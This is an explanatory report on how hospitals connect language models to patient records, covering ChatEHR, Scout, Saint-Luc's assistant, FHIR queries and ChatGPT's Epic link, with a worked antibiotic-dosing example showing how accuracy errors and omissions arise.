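# Connecting Language Models to Patient Records: Benefits, Accuracy Risks and Privacy

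## What a patient record adds to a clinical question

An electronic health record (EHR), or chart, is the digital file a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient, containing notes, test results, medications, allergies, procedures and orders. A language model is an AI system that takes in and produces text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A doctor might ask one to turn rough notes into a referral letter. Until recently, anyone who wanted a model's help with a particular patient had to describe the patient in the question or copy parts of the chart into a chat window. Hospitals and AI companies now connect the model directly to the record, so it receives the patient's data along with the question.

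In January 2024, Stanford Medicine, a university health system in California, gave its staff a secure chat tool with no link to patient records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that having to copy and paste kept people from using the tool for work that needed a long patient history. Its successor, ChatEHR, opens in a tab inside the record and loads the patient's history automatically. In September 2025, Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The value of connecting a chat tool to the record depends on what the record contains and what the clinician wants to know.

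### What the record holds and who writes it

Part of the record is made up of structured fields, each with a fixed meaning. A creatinine result, from a blood test of kidney function, has a number, a unit and a time. A medication order has a drug, a dose and a schedule. An allergy label marks a patient as allergic to a drug, whether or not anyone has tested for the allergy, and often has a second field for the reaction. Nurses keep flowsheets, which are long grids of temperatures, blood pressures, fluids in and out, and the state of each line (a tube left in a blood vessel to give drugs or fluids).

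Most of the rest of the record is prose. Doctors write an admission history, daily progress notes, reports of procedures and a discharge summary, and the reasons for their decisions often appear only there. If a drug was stopped in March because it made the patient faint, the medication list may show the date but not the reason. The record also includes X-rays and CT scans, but a text-only model can use only the radiologist's written report on them. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, could examine the chest X-ray itself and check where the tip of a catheter lies.

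Outside records come from other care providers, usually through a health information exchange, a network for sharing charts. More than half of ChatEHR sessions drew on them. Shah and colleagues relay one pilot user's account of a case in which almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy had led only to a diagnosis of "malignant neoplasm of uncertain differentiation". ChatEHR found an earlier outside diagnosis of an unusual form of squamous cell carcinoma, which the skin pathologists used to settle the case. Some outside records still arrive in packets, and Stanford Medicine's *Clinicians can ‘chat’ with medical records through new AI software, ChatEHR* (2025) mentions transfer patients whose packets run to hundreds of pages. The largest patient histories at Stanford come to 20 million tokens (word pieces), far more than anyone reads before a visit and more than fits into a model at once.

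Many people write in a patient's chart, and they write for different readers. Nurses write so that the next shift can take over. Doctors write to remember, to inform colleagues and sometimes to defend a decision later. Laboratory machines file results automatically. In the United States, much of the writing also serves billing, because insurers pay against codes for diagnoses and procedures and expect documentation behind each code. The Shah Lab at Stanford lists several automated uses of the record that have little to do with bedside care, including reviewing accounts with a stop on the bill and monitoring surgical infections. A diagnosis code may therefore be in the chart because someone had to justify a test, which is one of several ways a chart can mislead.

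### Grounding and the ways it fails

Grounding means making a model base its answer on supplied source material, here the patient's record, and not only on what it learned in training. If a clinician asks about a patient's potassium, an ungrounded model can give the normal range, while a grounded one can give this morning's value. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that Scout, a tool that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation built and runs, answers questions about a single patient and also links every claim to the data behind it, so that the reader can check it.

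A model can make mistakes about a patient even when it has the right chart. Shah and colleagues divide statements that the record does not support, which they call unsupported claims, into hallucinations and inaccuracies. A hallucination is about something that appears nowhere in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, as when a summary gives a lab value of 5.0 but the chart has 3.5. Inaccuracies also include subtler errors, such as presenting a "probable" diagnosis as definite or crediting a note to the wrong author.

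An omission is a relevant fact that is in the record but missing from the answer, such as a blood thinner left out of a list of current drugs. Omissions are harder to count. The Stanford method checks whether the chart supports each piece of a summary, so it does not detect facts that the summary leaves out.

Medical writers often use "hallucination" more loosely. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning by language models, applies it to anything that sounds reasonable but is false, including wrong drug doses, fabricated diseases and citations to research that does not exist. A wrong textbook dose is a hallucination in this loose sense even if no chart is involved. In the strict sense, even a true statement about the patient can count as a hallucination if nobody wrote the fact down.

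### One patient, with and without her chart

Suppose a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg develops a fever in hospital. Her record shows a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL, a penicillin allergy label with the reaction "rash", a prescription for warfarin (a drug that slows clotting), and a central line (a catheter in a large vein) that has been in place for 12 days. A clinician asks which antibiotic to give and at what dose. This fictional case is not treatment advice, and a doctor at the bedside would consider much more than these four facts.

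If the clinician types only that a patient in hospital has a fever, a model without the record can still help. It can list likely sources of infection, recommend blood cultures before the first antibiotic dose, and name antibiotics that act against many kinds of bacteria, with their standard doses. The list would probably include cefepime, a cephalosporin, which is a type of antibiotic chemically related to penicillin. Cefepime is a useful example because its official US prescribing information is relevant to all four facts. Baxter's *CEFEPIME injection, for intravenous use* (2025) gives the highest adult dose as 2 g into a vein every 8 hours. Patients receive this dose when, for example, they have a fever and a dangerously low count of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria.

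A careful general answer would add that the choice depends on the patient's kidney function, allergies, other drugs and lines, but the model cannot check any of these without the record. A clinician could remove much of the difference by typing in all four facts. The connected record supplies facts that the person asking did not know, forgot or had no time to type.

#### Creatinine

The kidneys clear cefepime from the body, so the dose follows the creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function in millilitres of blood per minute. When a blood creatinine is all there is to go on, Baxter gives the Cockcroft-Gault formula for it:

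creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

For this patient, the numerator is 62 × 60 = 3,720 and the denominator is 72 × 2.1 = 151.2. Dividing them gives 24.6, and multiplying by 0.85 gives about 21 mL/min.

A patient with a clearance above 60 who needs the highest dose gets 2 g every 8 hours. The interval lengthens to 12 hours for a clearance between 30 and 60, and to 24 hours between 11 and 29, where this woman falls. Her daily total drops from 6 g to 2 g. The first dose stays the same, which matters in a feverish patient because treatment can start before the calculation is done.

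Her age and weight account for much of her low clearance. Even with a normal creatinine of 0.9, her clearance would be about 49, and the standard schedule would be too much for her.

Baxter lists confusion, loss of speech, seizures and coma among the reactions to cefepime. Some cases were fatal, and most occurred in patients with poor kidney function whose doctors had not adjusted the dose. An older label from the FDA (2016) highlights the risk to elderly patients with poor kidney function who are given unadjusted doses. Confusion in a feverish 78-year-old woman also has other obvious explanations, so staff might be slow to suspect the drug.

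The formula works only if her creatinine is steady. If it was 1.2 two days ago and is still climbing, her kidneys are working less well than 21 mL/min suggests, since creatinine takes time to build up in the blood. Detecting the rise requires the earlier results in her chart, not just the current value of 2.1.

#### The allergy label

Baxter rules out cefepime for anyone who has had an immediate allergic reaction to a penicillin, and says up to 10% of penicillin-allergic patients may also react to related antibiotics. A penicillin allergy in the record therefore matters, but the word "rash" alone does not show which kind of reaction the patient had. A rash within minutes, with swelling and trouble breathing, suggests an immediate reaction. *Drug allergy* (Khan, Banerji and colleagues, 2022), the US guideline for allergists, defines a delayed reaction as one that begins at least six hours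 after a dose, and most of these appear one to two weeks after the patient starts the drug. The guideline recommends that doctors sort patients by the kind of reaction they had. To do that, somebody has to find the old note that describes the rash, find a past order for a cephalosporin that the patient took without trouble, or ask the patient.

The authorities do not fully agree either. Preusker, a pharmacist at Nebraska Medicine, reads the same guideline as allowing cephalosporins that do not cross-react with penicillin, such as cefazolin, even after anaphylaxis, the most dangerous kind of immediate reaction. She reports that doctors may give carbapenems, another related family, without testing or extra precautions. Avoiding the whole group affects many patients. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Addressing Reported Penicillin Allergy* states that up to 16% of inpatients have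 a reported penicillin allergy, and these patients often receive costlier and broader antibiotics than they need. A model that treats every penicillin allergy label as a ban on the whole group would make this overuse worse.

#### Warfarin

Because this patient takes warfarin, she needs closer monitoring after starting cefepime, and some of the alternatives are less suitable, though the cefepime dose stays the same. Taro's *Warfarin Sodium Tablets Prescribing Information* (2022) lists antibiotics among the drugs that interact with warfarin. The warfarin label at NDC List calls for more frequent checks of the INR, a blood test of clotting time, whenever a patient starts or stops an antibiotic, even for a short course. Cefepime also affects clotting independently of warfarin, and Baxter lists patients with poor kidney function among those at risk, so the risks indicated by her creatinine and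 her warfarin use compound each other. If the general answer had proposed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common choice for urinary infections, the interaction would be worse. Harvard Health's *Ask the doctor* says that drug directly strengthens warfarin's effect and raises the risk of dangerous bleeding.

#### The central line

A line that has been in for 12 days is a likely source of the fever, and it changes which organisms are likely to be the cause. According to Fabre (2023), in *Vascular Catheter-Associated Infection*, staphylococci account for half of such infections: 37% are coagulase-negative species, which live on the skin, and 13% are *Staphylococcus aureus*. Another 13% are enterococci, 14% are gram-negative bacilli, which include *E. coli*, and 8% are *Candida*, a yeast that antibacterial drugs do not affect.

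Cefepime alone now looks doubtful. Its label does not include infected lines, and it covers *S. aureus* only in skin infections, and only strains that methicillin-type drugs can kill. Where resistant strains are common, doctors often start vancomycin, which the kidneys also clear, so the creatinine matters for its dose too. The clinician did not ask whether the catheter should stay in, but the record makes that question relevant. According to MDedge's review of line infections, it is one of the first decisions to make.

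#### The answer with all four facts

An answer that uses the chart would differ from the general one in almost every part. It would recommend a full first dose, then a third of the usual daily amount, and checking whether the creatinine is rising. It would also recommend finding out what the rash was, scheduling INR tests, widening antibiotic cover to include resistant staphylococci and considering whether to remove the line.

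Omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies could each harm this patient in a different way. If the model omits her warfarin, the dose is still right, but her bleeding risk goes unmonitored. If it hallucinates a history of resistant infection, she could be given vancomycin unnecessarily. If it swaps two digits and misreads her creatinine as 1.2, the formula gives about 37 mL/min. That moves her up a dosing band and doubles her daily cefepime, and the answer would look just as careful as a correct one.

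### Finding a fact and advising on care

Answering the clinician's question meant finding the creatinine, the allergy label, the warfarin and the date the line went in, then deciding what to do in light of them. The date has one right answer, which a reader can check against the chart. But two good doctors with the same chart may disagree about whether the line should come out, so testing that advice takes expert judges or, better, data on what happened to patients. A high score on finding facts in the record is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

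Hospitals make this distinction when they describe their tools. Stanford Medicine's examples of typical questions for ChatEHR include whether a patient has allergies, what the latest cholesterol test found and whether a colonoscopy was normal. Its chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, says the software gathers information and is not meant for medical advice. Most use has fit that description. In the first months after launch, 30.3% of queries were for summaries and 27.6% were for reviews of the record, such as checking whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy.

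The standing instructions that Shah and colleagues wrote for ChatEHR are even stricter. The model must use only facts in the notes and must not fill gaps with general medical knowledge. Taken literally, that rules out most of the antibiotic answer. The notes contain the creatinine, but the once-daily dose for a clearance of 21 mL/min comes from a drug label. Unless the laboratory had already put the clearance in the chart, even the figure of 21 would arguably fail Stanford's check on summaries, which rejects any fact that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge.

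In practice, the model's answers can cross this boundary. Stanford chose those instructions from three candidates by having a physician score 150 answers, and the test questions included diagnostic reasoning and management plans, which are advice by most definitions. A clinician who asks for a summary of the infection so far may get a sentence on what the team seems to be planning, which the model has to interpret the notes to write.

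Models have also performed differently on the two so far. Shah and colleagues cite their earlier 2025 evaluation, in which most models wrote clinical documents and messages to patients well but struggled to support clinical decisions. Lookup itself varies in difficulty. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and gave it six retrieval tasks from the infection control team's daily work. It did the simple tasks almost perfectly but had trouble with the complex ones. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025 and newer models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date.

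## How a record is passed to a language model

Before a model can use a patient's creatinine result, software has to find it in the hospital's database, confirm that the person asking may see it, and turn it into text. Hospitals mostly fetch the data through a standard called FHIR. They differ in how much of the chart they give the model and in whether the clinician, a fixed rule or the model selects it.

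### FHIR, the common format

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is both a format for health data and an interface through which software requests it. Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026), in *FHIRPath-QA*, call it the dominant framework for exchanging records and note that the United States requires systems to support such an interface. FHIR divides a chart into small units called resources. The creatinine of the feverish patient in the earlier example might look like this:

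```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": {
    "coding": [{ "code": "2160-0" }],
    "text": "Creatinine, serum"
  },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/1047" },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-12-01T06:10:00Z",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 2.1, "unit": "mg/dL" }
}
```

The code 2160-0 comes from LOINC, an international catalogue of laboratory tests, so software can find the result whatever name the local laboratory uses. The "subject" line links to a separate resource with the patient's details. The result from two days earlier would be another Observation with its own time.

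Other resource types hold diagnoses, hospital stays and procedures. Prescriptions are MedicationRequests, while doses a nurse gave in hospital are MedicationAdministrations, so the question "Is she on warfarin?" can have two different answers. Some facts are spread over several linked resources. For example, to find out whether the last blood culture grew anything, software has to follow links from the specimen to the test result and then to any organism. FHIR can also carry notes, as documents with a title and a date. Some data do not fit FHIR. Shah and colleagues report that referral records and organ transplant information reach ChatEHR in other formats.

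### From the clinician's question to the answer

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs its own assistant inside Epic, the record system it has used since 2020. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the assistant processes a question.

A doctor starts the assistant inside Epic with a patient's chart open. She has already signed in, so she does not have to identify herself again. Epic issues an access token, a temporary digital pass, through a procedure called SMART on FHIR. The token restricts the assistant to data about this patient that the doctor may see and the hospital has approved for this application. A colleague in a different role who asks the same question may therefore get a less complete answer.

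The assistant uses the token to request resources from Epic, such as allergies, medications and notes. Software turns them into text and adds them to the doctor's question, and the model receives everything as one long document. The answer appears with a list of its sources, and the doctor can click one to open the original in Epic.

The permission check keeps the assistant out of charts that the doctor has no right to open, but it doesn't ensure that the data request returned everything relevant. If a test result fails to come back, the text the model receives looks the same as if the test had never been done.

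Attempts to ask questions of a patient's chart in ordinary language are older than chatbots. Hospitals had keyword search, which often returned whole documents, and Frew and colleagues describe research, including MIMICSQL (2020) and EHRSQL (2022), that turned questions into database queries. MedAlign (2023), an early benchmark for general-purpose language models, used instructions that clinicians wrote about real patients' records. Stanford conceived ChatEHR in November 2023 and gave it to its first 15 pilot users in January 2025. Saint-Luc opened its assistant to the whole hospital in May 2025, and Duke began enrolling pilot users for Scout that September.

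### Loading the record: ChatEHR

The most direct design puts the record itself into the model's context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. In ChatEHR, a clinician first uses a menu to select a time range and kinds of data, such as notes, lab results or outside records. Stanford added these choices during the pilot in response to feedback. The software then gathers the matching data, counts the tokens and chooses a model based on that count. If the data exceed that model's window, the software splits them into chunks, sends the chunks to the model in parallel and combines the partial answers into one.

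About two-thirds of queries are at least 120,000 tokens long, but most answers arrive within 20 seconds. The slowest take up to 50 seconds. For complex patients, assembling the record accounts for over 95% of the wait. An average query costs $0.16.

The main strength of this design is that it doesn't rely on a search step to select the relevant passages in advance. The pathologists who learned of an old outside diagnosis through ChatEHR might never have thought to search for it. The design is also better suited to broad requests, such as a summary of ten years of care, than an approach that retrieves only a few passages.

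Models tend to use very long inputs less reliably than short ones, which Frew and colleagues give as one reason to avoid loading whole records. Splitting a record into chunks creates another risk. If a creatinine of 1.2 falls in one chunk and a later value of 2.1 in another, no single chunk shows the rise, and the answer will include it only if the assembly step puts the two values together. Shah and colleagues list mistakes in the order of events among the typical errors in ChatEHR's summaries and describe the handling of time as an unsolved problem, but they do not attribute this to splitting.

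The menu can also cause omissions. A clinician who selects the past year will not get a note from three years ago that describes the penicillin rash. ChatEHR's standing instructions partly cover this case, since a model that cannot find something should mention that the information may lie outside the chosen period.

In two early pilots at Stanford, reviewers found two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, but only an eighth of the shift summaries for nurses. The team concluded that it needed custom data retrieval to choose the right data for a task, with real-time access for tasks like the nurses' summaries.

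### Retrieving a selection: Saint-Luc

Retrieval means searching the record for passages relevant to the question and giving the model only those. In a common version, software cuts documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Saint-Luc uses embeddings to search its own procedures and guidelines.

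Saint-Luc uses simpler rules for the patient's chart. For each question, the software fetches the list of all signed documents and drops those addressed to the patient and those with little information. It then gives the model at most 20 of the rest, stopping at 50,000 characters, or perhaps 12,000 tokens. From other care providers in Brussels, it takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports, on the assumption that a discharge letter contains what the next doctor needs to know.

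The model receives some facts whatever the question, including the patient's age and sex, active allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations. Each clinical entry carries the date it was recorded, so that the model can flag old ones. The feverish patient's penicillin allergy label and warfarin would always be included. Griot and colleagues do not list laboratory results in this fixed set, so her creatinine would probably have to come from a note.

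The hospital runs the model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server, which cost $400,000 and also handles other work, such as clinical coding. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000. The cap on text limits the computation needed for each question, which helps a hospital with a single server.

In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen of them used it daily, and five gave up after trying it. Saint-Luc then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and just over half of these users used it at least once a week. Staff used it more for finding information and less for advice than the pilot group had. Differential diagnosis, the listing of possible causes, made up 25% of pilot conversations.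 The closest category in the later period, clinical decision support, made up 11%.

Omissions were the most common reason physicians in the pilot gave for a negative rating. Of the 16 reasons given, six were omissions, two were factual errors and one was a hallucination. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology. Griot and colleagues traced one omission to pathology results that the hospital's FHIR system had not indexed correctly, which a better model would not have fixed. Physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers, so these numbers indicate which failures doctors notice but are weak evidence of how often failures happen.

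### Letting an agent search: Scout

An agent is a model that works in steps, choosing its own searches or other actions until it has an answer. Duke's Scout has a main model, the orchestrator, that plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents with narrower jobs. Gao, Balu and colleagues explain in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* that the software starts fetching a patient's data as soon as someone asks about that patient, to shorten the wait. For a simple question about the notes, the orchestrator calls a single subagent, which picks out the relevant passages. For a harder question, it calls several, each covering one kind of data. The laboratory subagent, for example, uses the question to decide how to filter the results.

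If a clinician asks how a drug has affected a patient's blood tests, Scout can first find when doctors ordered the drug and then search for test results from the following weeks. The second search depends on the results of the first, so a single round of retrieval would work poorly. For the feverish patient, an agent that found the word "rash" could look for the note that describes it, and then for past cephalosporin orders.

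From late September to the end of December 2025, pilot users sent Scout 6,641 questions. More than half were requests for summaries or broad chart review. In a separate randomized trial, staff finished their chart tasks 37.6% faster with Scout.

An agent can easily miss a fact by never searching for it. If the orchestrator does not call the laboratory subagent, the answer will leave out creatinine, and the clinician may not notice. One mistake can also cause another. For example, a wrong start date for a drug leads the agent to search the wrong weeks. Frew and colleagues point to FHIR-AgentBench, a 2025 test in which agents consistently failed to follow links from one resource to another. Models have become much better at long, multi-step work since then, so the problem has probably shrunk. Extra steps also take time, so Scout has a faster path for simple questions.

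### Writing a query: FHIRPath-QA

A model can also help to answer a question about a chart without reading any of it. Frew and colleagues had models translate questions into FHIRPath, a query language for FHIR data, and ordinary software then ran each query on the patient's record. A query for the latest creatinine could look like this:

```
Bundle.entry.resource
  .where(resourceType='Observation' and code.coding.code='2160-0')
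  .sort(effectiveDateTime).last()
  .valueQuantity.value
```

The software takes all of the patient's resources, keeps the creatinine results, sorts them by date and returns the latest value, 2.1. The model never handles the number, so it cannot swap the digits.

To test the method, Frew and colleagues used real hospital records of 100 patients and questions built from 61 templates, some in a clinician's wording and some in a patient's. They compared it with a retrieval method in which the model chose relevant resources and then read their contents. A "failure" in their results means that a method gave no usable answer, either because the retrieved data overflowed the context window or because the query broke the rules of the language. On clinician-phrased questions, two of OpenAI's models scored as follows (token use is the average over all questions):

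| Model and method | Tokens per question | Failure rate | Accuracy | Accuracy without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, retrieval | about 630,000 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| o4-mini, query | 1,609 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, retrieval | about 577,000 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, query | 697 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With o4-mini, querying the data instead of reading it cut token use 391-fold and failures by three-quarters, but barely changed accuracy. Reading worked better when the data fitted into the context window. GPT-4.1-mini, which has a longer context window, got the best overall score using retrieval.

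The models were poor at FHIRPath partly because their training data contained little of it. Extra training on examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 27% to 79% on new wordings of familiar questions, but accuracy fell on types of resource that the training had left out. These are all small models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. The saving in tokens should last, because the model receives only the question and some instructions, however long the chart is.

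A valid query can still answer the wrong question. In some of the specially trained models, up to 30% of errors came from the date filter. When asked for the last intravenous prescription "until last year", a model wrote a query that ran to the end of the current year, so the software returned a prescription that was nine months too late. Another query looked for dates in a type of resource that has none and returned an empty list. This is alarming in medicine because a faulty search for allergies would return the same empty list as a correct search on a patient who has none.

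The method also works only on structured fields. It could find the word "rash" in the allergy entry but not the old note that describes what happened. Queries therefore seem more useful for finding exact values and counts, alongside other tools, than as a replacement for reading notes.

### ChatGPT's connection to Epic

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect Epic to ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for health organizations. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), clinicians can bring a patient's data into ChatGPT or, where the hospital supports it, use ChatGPT inside the Epic chart. The seven launch partners included HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and UCSF Health. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* names UCSF Health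 as the pilot partner.

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* gives the set-up steps. The hospital's Epic team downloads and enables OpenAI's app. An administrator then creates a plugin in ChatGPT, enters the address of the hospital's FHIR interface and chooses which staff roles may use it. OpenAI tells hospitals to test the connection on synthetic records before connecting real ones.

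Each clinician then signs in with her own Epic account through OAuth, a standard that gives an app limited access without revealing the user's password. Her chart permissions still apply, so ChatGPT cannot open a chart that she cannot open in Epic. The connection is read-only for now, so ChatGPT cannot use it to change the record, place an order or message a patient. A wrong cefepime dose would therefore reach the patient only if a clinician acted on it.

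In OpenAI's sample questions, the clinician identifies the patient by record number or full name. Saint-Luc's assistant selects the patient whose chart is already open, which seems safer because two patients in a large hospital group may share a name.

What ChatGPT can read depends on which data the hospital has approved. OpenAI mentions notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results. If a hospital had not approved the allergy resource, the penicillin label might be missing unless a note repeated it. A clinician who has used the tool for months could easily forget this gap.

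At the same time, OpenAI launched a second plugin, which covers public sources such as DailyMed, the US government's collection of drug labels. With both plugins, a clinician could get a patient's creatinine from the chart and the cefepime dosing table from the label in one conversation. ChatEHR is instructed to use only the patient's notes, so it is not allowed to combine the two.

### Other products

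Epic has its own AI tools, including Art for clinicians. Epic says clinicians use Art's chart summaries over 16 million times a month. Shah and colleagues criticized Epic's tools for being split by task and role, so that a pathologist could not get a chart summary before examining a slide. Epic has since moved toward open-ended questions, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic plans for Art to answer them from notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. In March 2026, Epic began a pilot at Tampa General Hospital in which doctors can ask aloud for information in the chart (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to adopt Epic's new tool for outpatient visits, which also draws on patient records (Hughes, 2026).

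*Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) describes an October release that lets Epic's agents go beyond the record to get information and carry out tasks in other companies' software. ChatGPT's link to Epic, by comparison, is read-only.

Oracle Health, a competitor of Epic, added AI chart review to its clinical agent in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*). The same month, Abridge, which sells AI note-taking to hospitals, extended an agent connected to the chart across more than 300 health systems (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*). Hospitals also continue to build their own tools. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, which was in testing in January 2026, searches notes, images and scanned documents. ChatEHR's users had also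 asked for scanned documents to be included.

Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare has connectors to reference sources such as Medicare's coverage database. The company HealthEx links Claude to patients' own records, and Fortune (2026) reports that Claude fetches only the portions relevant to each question. Claude fetches them through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside data. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's health lead, said in November that AI would need more complete records and stronger validation before it could act for patients (Deans, 2026). Microsoft and Google are suppliers to the hospitals' own systems. Duke reaches OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Stanford's earlier chat tool, SecureGPT, offers Google's models among others.

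### What a citation to the record proves

A citation links an answer to the part of the chart it is based on. Saint-Luc's assistant lists the documents it consulted, so a doctor who doubts one sentence may have to look through several of them. Scout links each claim to its source, and a citation to a note opens an "evidence card" with the relevant passage. Shah and colleagues were still planning citations for ChatEHR when they described it.

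A language model that writes its own citations can invent one. In Scout, the software carries the identifier of each note or result through every step to the final answer, so each citation should link to a real item. The model can still cite an item that does not support its claim, and a reader has to compare the two to find the error.

Even a passage that matches the claim may be out of date. Gao and colleagues checked Scout's answers for five patients by hand and found that it sometimes relied on old information that newer notes contradicted. If an answer gives the feverish patient's creatinine as 1.2 and links to the result from two days ago, the number matches the source, but the cefepime dose based on it is too high. Similarly, a link to her allergy label shows only that someone entered the allergy.

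A claim without a citation may still be true. Two of the six claims that the Duke reviewers classed as unsupported were correct, but Scout had not cited a source for them. Citations also do not reveal omissions. An answer could leave out the warfarin even if every citation in it were accurate, and the doctor would discover this only if she already knew about the drug or went back to the chart.

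## Three views on connecting records to AI

Most people who write about language models in hospitals expect them to have some place there, but they disagree about what has to come first. Some would connect the model to the patient's chart as soon as possible, because an answer that doesn't account for the individual patient can be dangerous. Others distrust the chart and would give the model only tasks whose results someone can check. A third group would decide which people and systems may read patient data before connecting anything. One person can hold more than one of these views. Nigam Shah, who led the development of ChatEHR, has argued both for connecting charts and for keeping models to narrow tasks.

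### Connect the record

The first argument for connection is that a model without the record can give an answer that is right in general but wrong for the patient, such as the standard cefepime dose for the feverish woman with poor kidney function. Shah and colleagues conclude that safe and effective clinical use depends on "real-time access to the longitudinal medical record", a place inside clinicians' normal software, and continuous evaluation with user training. During ChatEHR's pilot, Shah told Stanford Report (2025) that AI is "not helpful unless it's embedded in their workflow". Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer (CIO) of Reid Health in Indiana, compares AI outside the record to "a capable assistant who sits outside the room", in a Becker's article that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. He expects embedded AI to go beyond reading the record and to listen, suggest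 and act in software that clinicians already trust.

Charts have also become too long for clinicians to read in the time they have. Griot and colleagues report that emergency physicians at Saint-Luc spend an average of 20 minutes per patient on the documents, and CHIBE's *Penn Medicine makes patient care easier with ChatGPT-like tool for medical records* says that preparing for a visit can take up to 45 minutes. Trang (2026), in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*, describes how Srinath Adusumalli, a cardiologist and Penn Medicine's chief health information officer, goes through charts the day before his 30-minute appointments. He can't do that when a patient books half an hour ahead. In that case, the alternative to an AI summary is a hurried skim rather than a careful reading of the whole chart. These figures explain why clinicians want help, but they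 don't show how often a hurried reader misses something important.

Supporters also argue that refusing a connection will not keep patient data away from language models, because staff can paste it into a chatbot. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that hospitals need governance committees to provide safe tools that meet clinicians' needs. The AMA presents this as a way to prevent "shadow AI", the use of unapproved tools. In April, on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, Gartner's *First Take* (2026) similarly urged CIOs to evaluate approved tools, to reduce the risk that medical staff would bypass IT governance.

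The shadow AI argument more directly supports providing an approved tool than connecting that tool to patient records. The connection matters where having to copy and paste discourages people from using the approved tool, as it did with Stanford's SecureGPT.

OpenAI argues more broadly that staff need patient data, medical evidence, public health care data and their hospital's own knowledge together. These are often in different places. Suresh Gunasekaran, the chief executive of UCSF Health, said his hospitals were exploring how the Epic connection could show teams "what has changed and what matters most" in a complex record. He spoke of its "potential" to save time and said UCSF was still working with frontline staff to validate it. He was supporting a promising pilot, and OpenAI published his comments in its announcement of a product it sells.

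### Distrust the record

Mistakes in a patient's chart carry over into the answers of a model that relies on it. Griot and colleagues, who built a connected assistant, describe one source of gaps in the chart. Doctors used to write a diagnosis only in their notes, but now they must also enter it in a structured field. This either takes extra time or leaves the documentation incomplete, often in the structured fields. Software that reads only the diagnosis list could miss heart failure that a doctor recorded only in a letter.

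Copied text causes a different problem. Doctors often start today's note from yesterday's, so a mistake can reappear throughout a long hospital stay. Suppose one doctor wrongly wrote that the feverish patient had gone into anaphylaxis after penicillin, and ten later notes repeated it. A model that reads all eleven notes could mistake them for separate observations, while a colleague who recognized the wording would realize that ten were copies.

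*‘This isn’t just hype’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, collected reactions to Epic's own AI tools. In it, Pam Austin, CIO of Ballad Health in Tennessee, advised hospitals to get the most out of the software they have before adding more, and to "make sure your data is clean". She was also enthusiastic about AI that extracts data from charts, and saw clean data as preparation for AI.

An answer that cites the chart can also look more reliable than it is. In February 2023, Tony Ambrozie, chief digital and information officer at Baptist Health South Florida, warned that ChatGPT sounds authoritative even when it is wrong. He thought providers would need to constantly evaluate its suggestions before acting on them, according to *The promises and pitfalls of ChatGPT* in Becker's Hospital Review. He was talking about a chatbot with no access to charts, but a link to a signed note gives the reader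 another reason to believe an answer, even if the note is wrong.

Penn Medicine may add software that checks whether the cited passage supports each claim in its Chart Hero tool. Yevgeniy Gitelman, who heads custom software at Penn's innovation center, told Trang that the extra step would slow the answers and might discourage people from using the tool. The software would also approve a false statement if the model had copied it accurately from an incorrect note. Gitelman still does not know when he would feel comfortable telling people they can stop double-checking.

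Models can also introduce mistakes into the chart. MDedge's *AI in Medicine* describes how Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, tested a tool that summarized his patients' histories. Some of his patients with prostate cancer had slightly raised results on a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is normal variation, but the model recorded this as progression of the disease. Parikh easily caught the error because he reviews all his notes after a visit, but he worried about what happens "if these mistakes go under the hood". If he had missed one, the next doctor or model to use the chart would have been working from a false report that the cancer was advancing.

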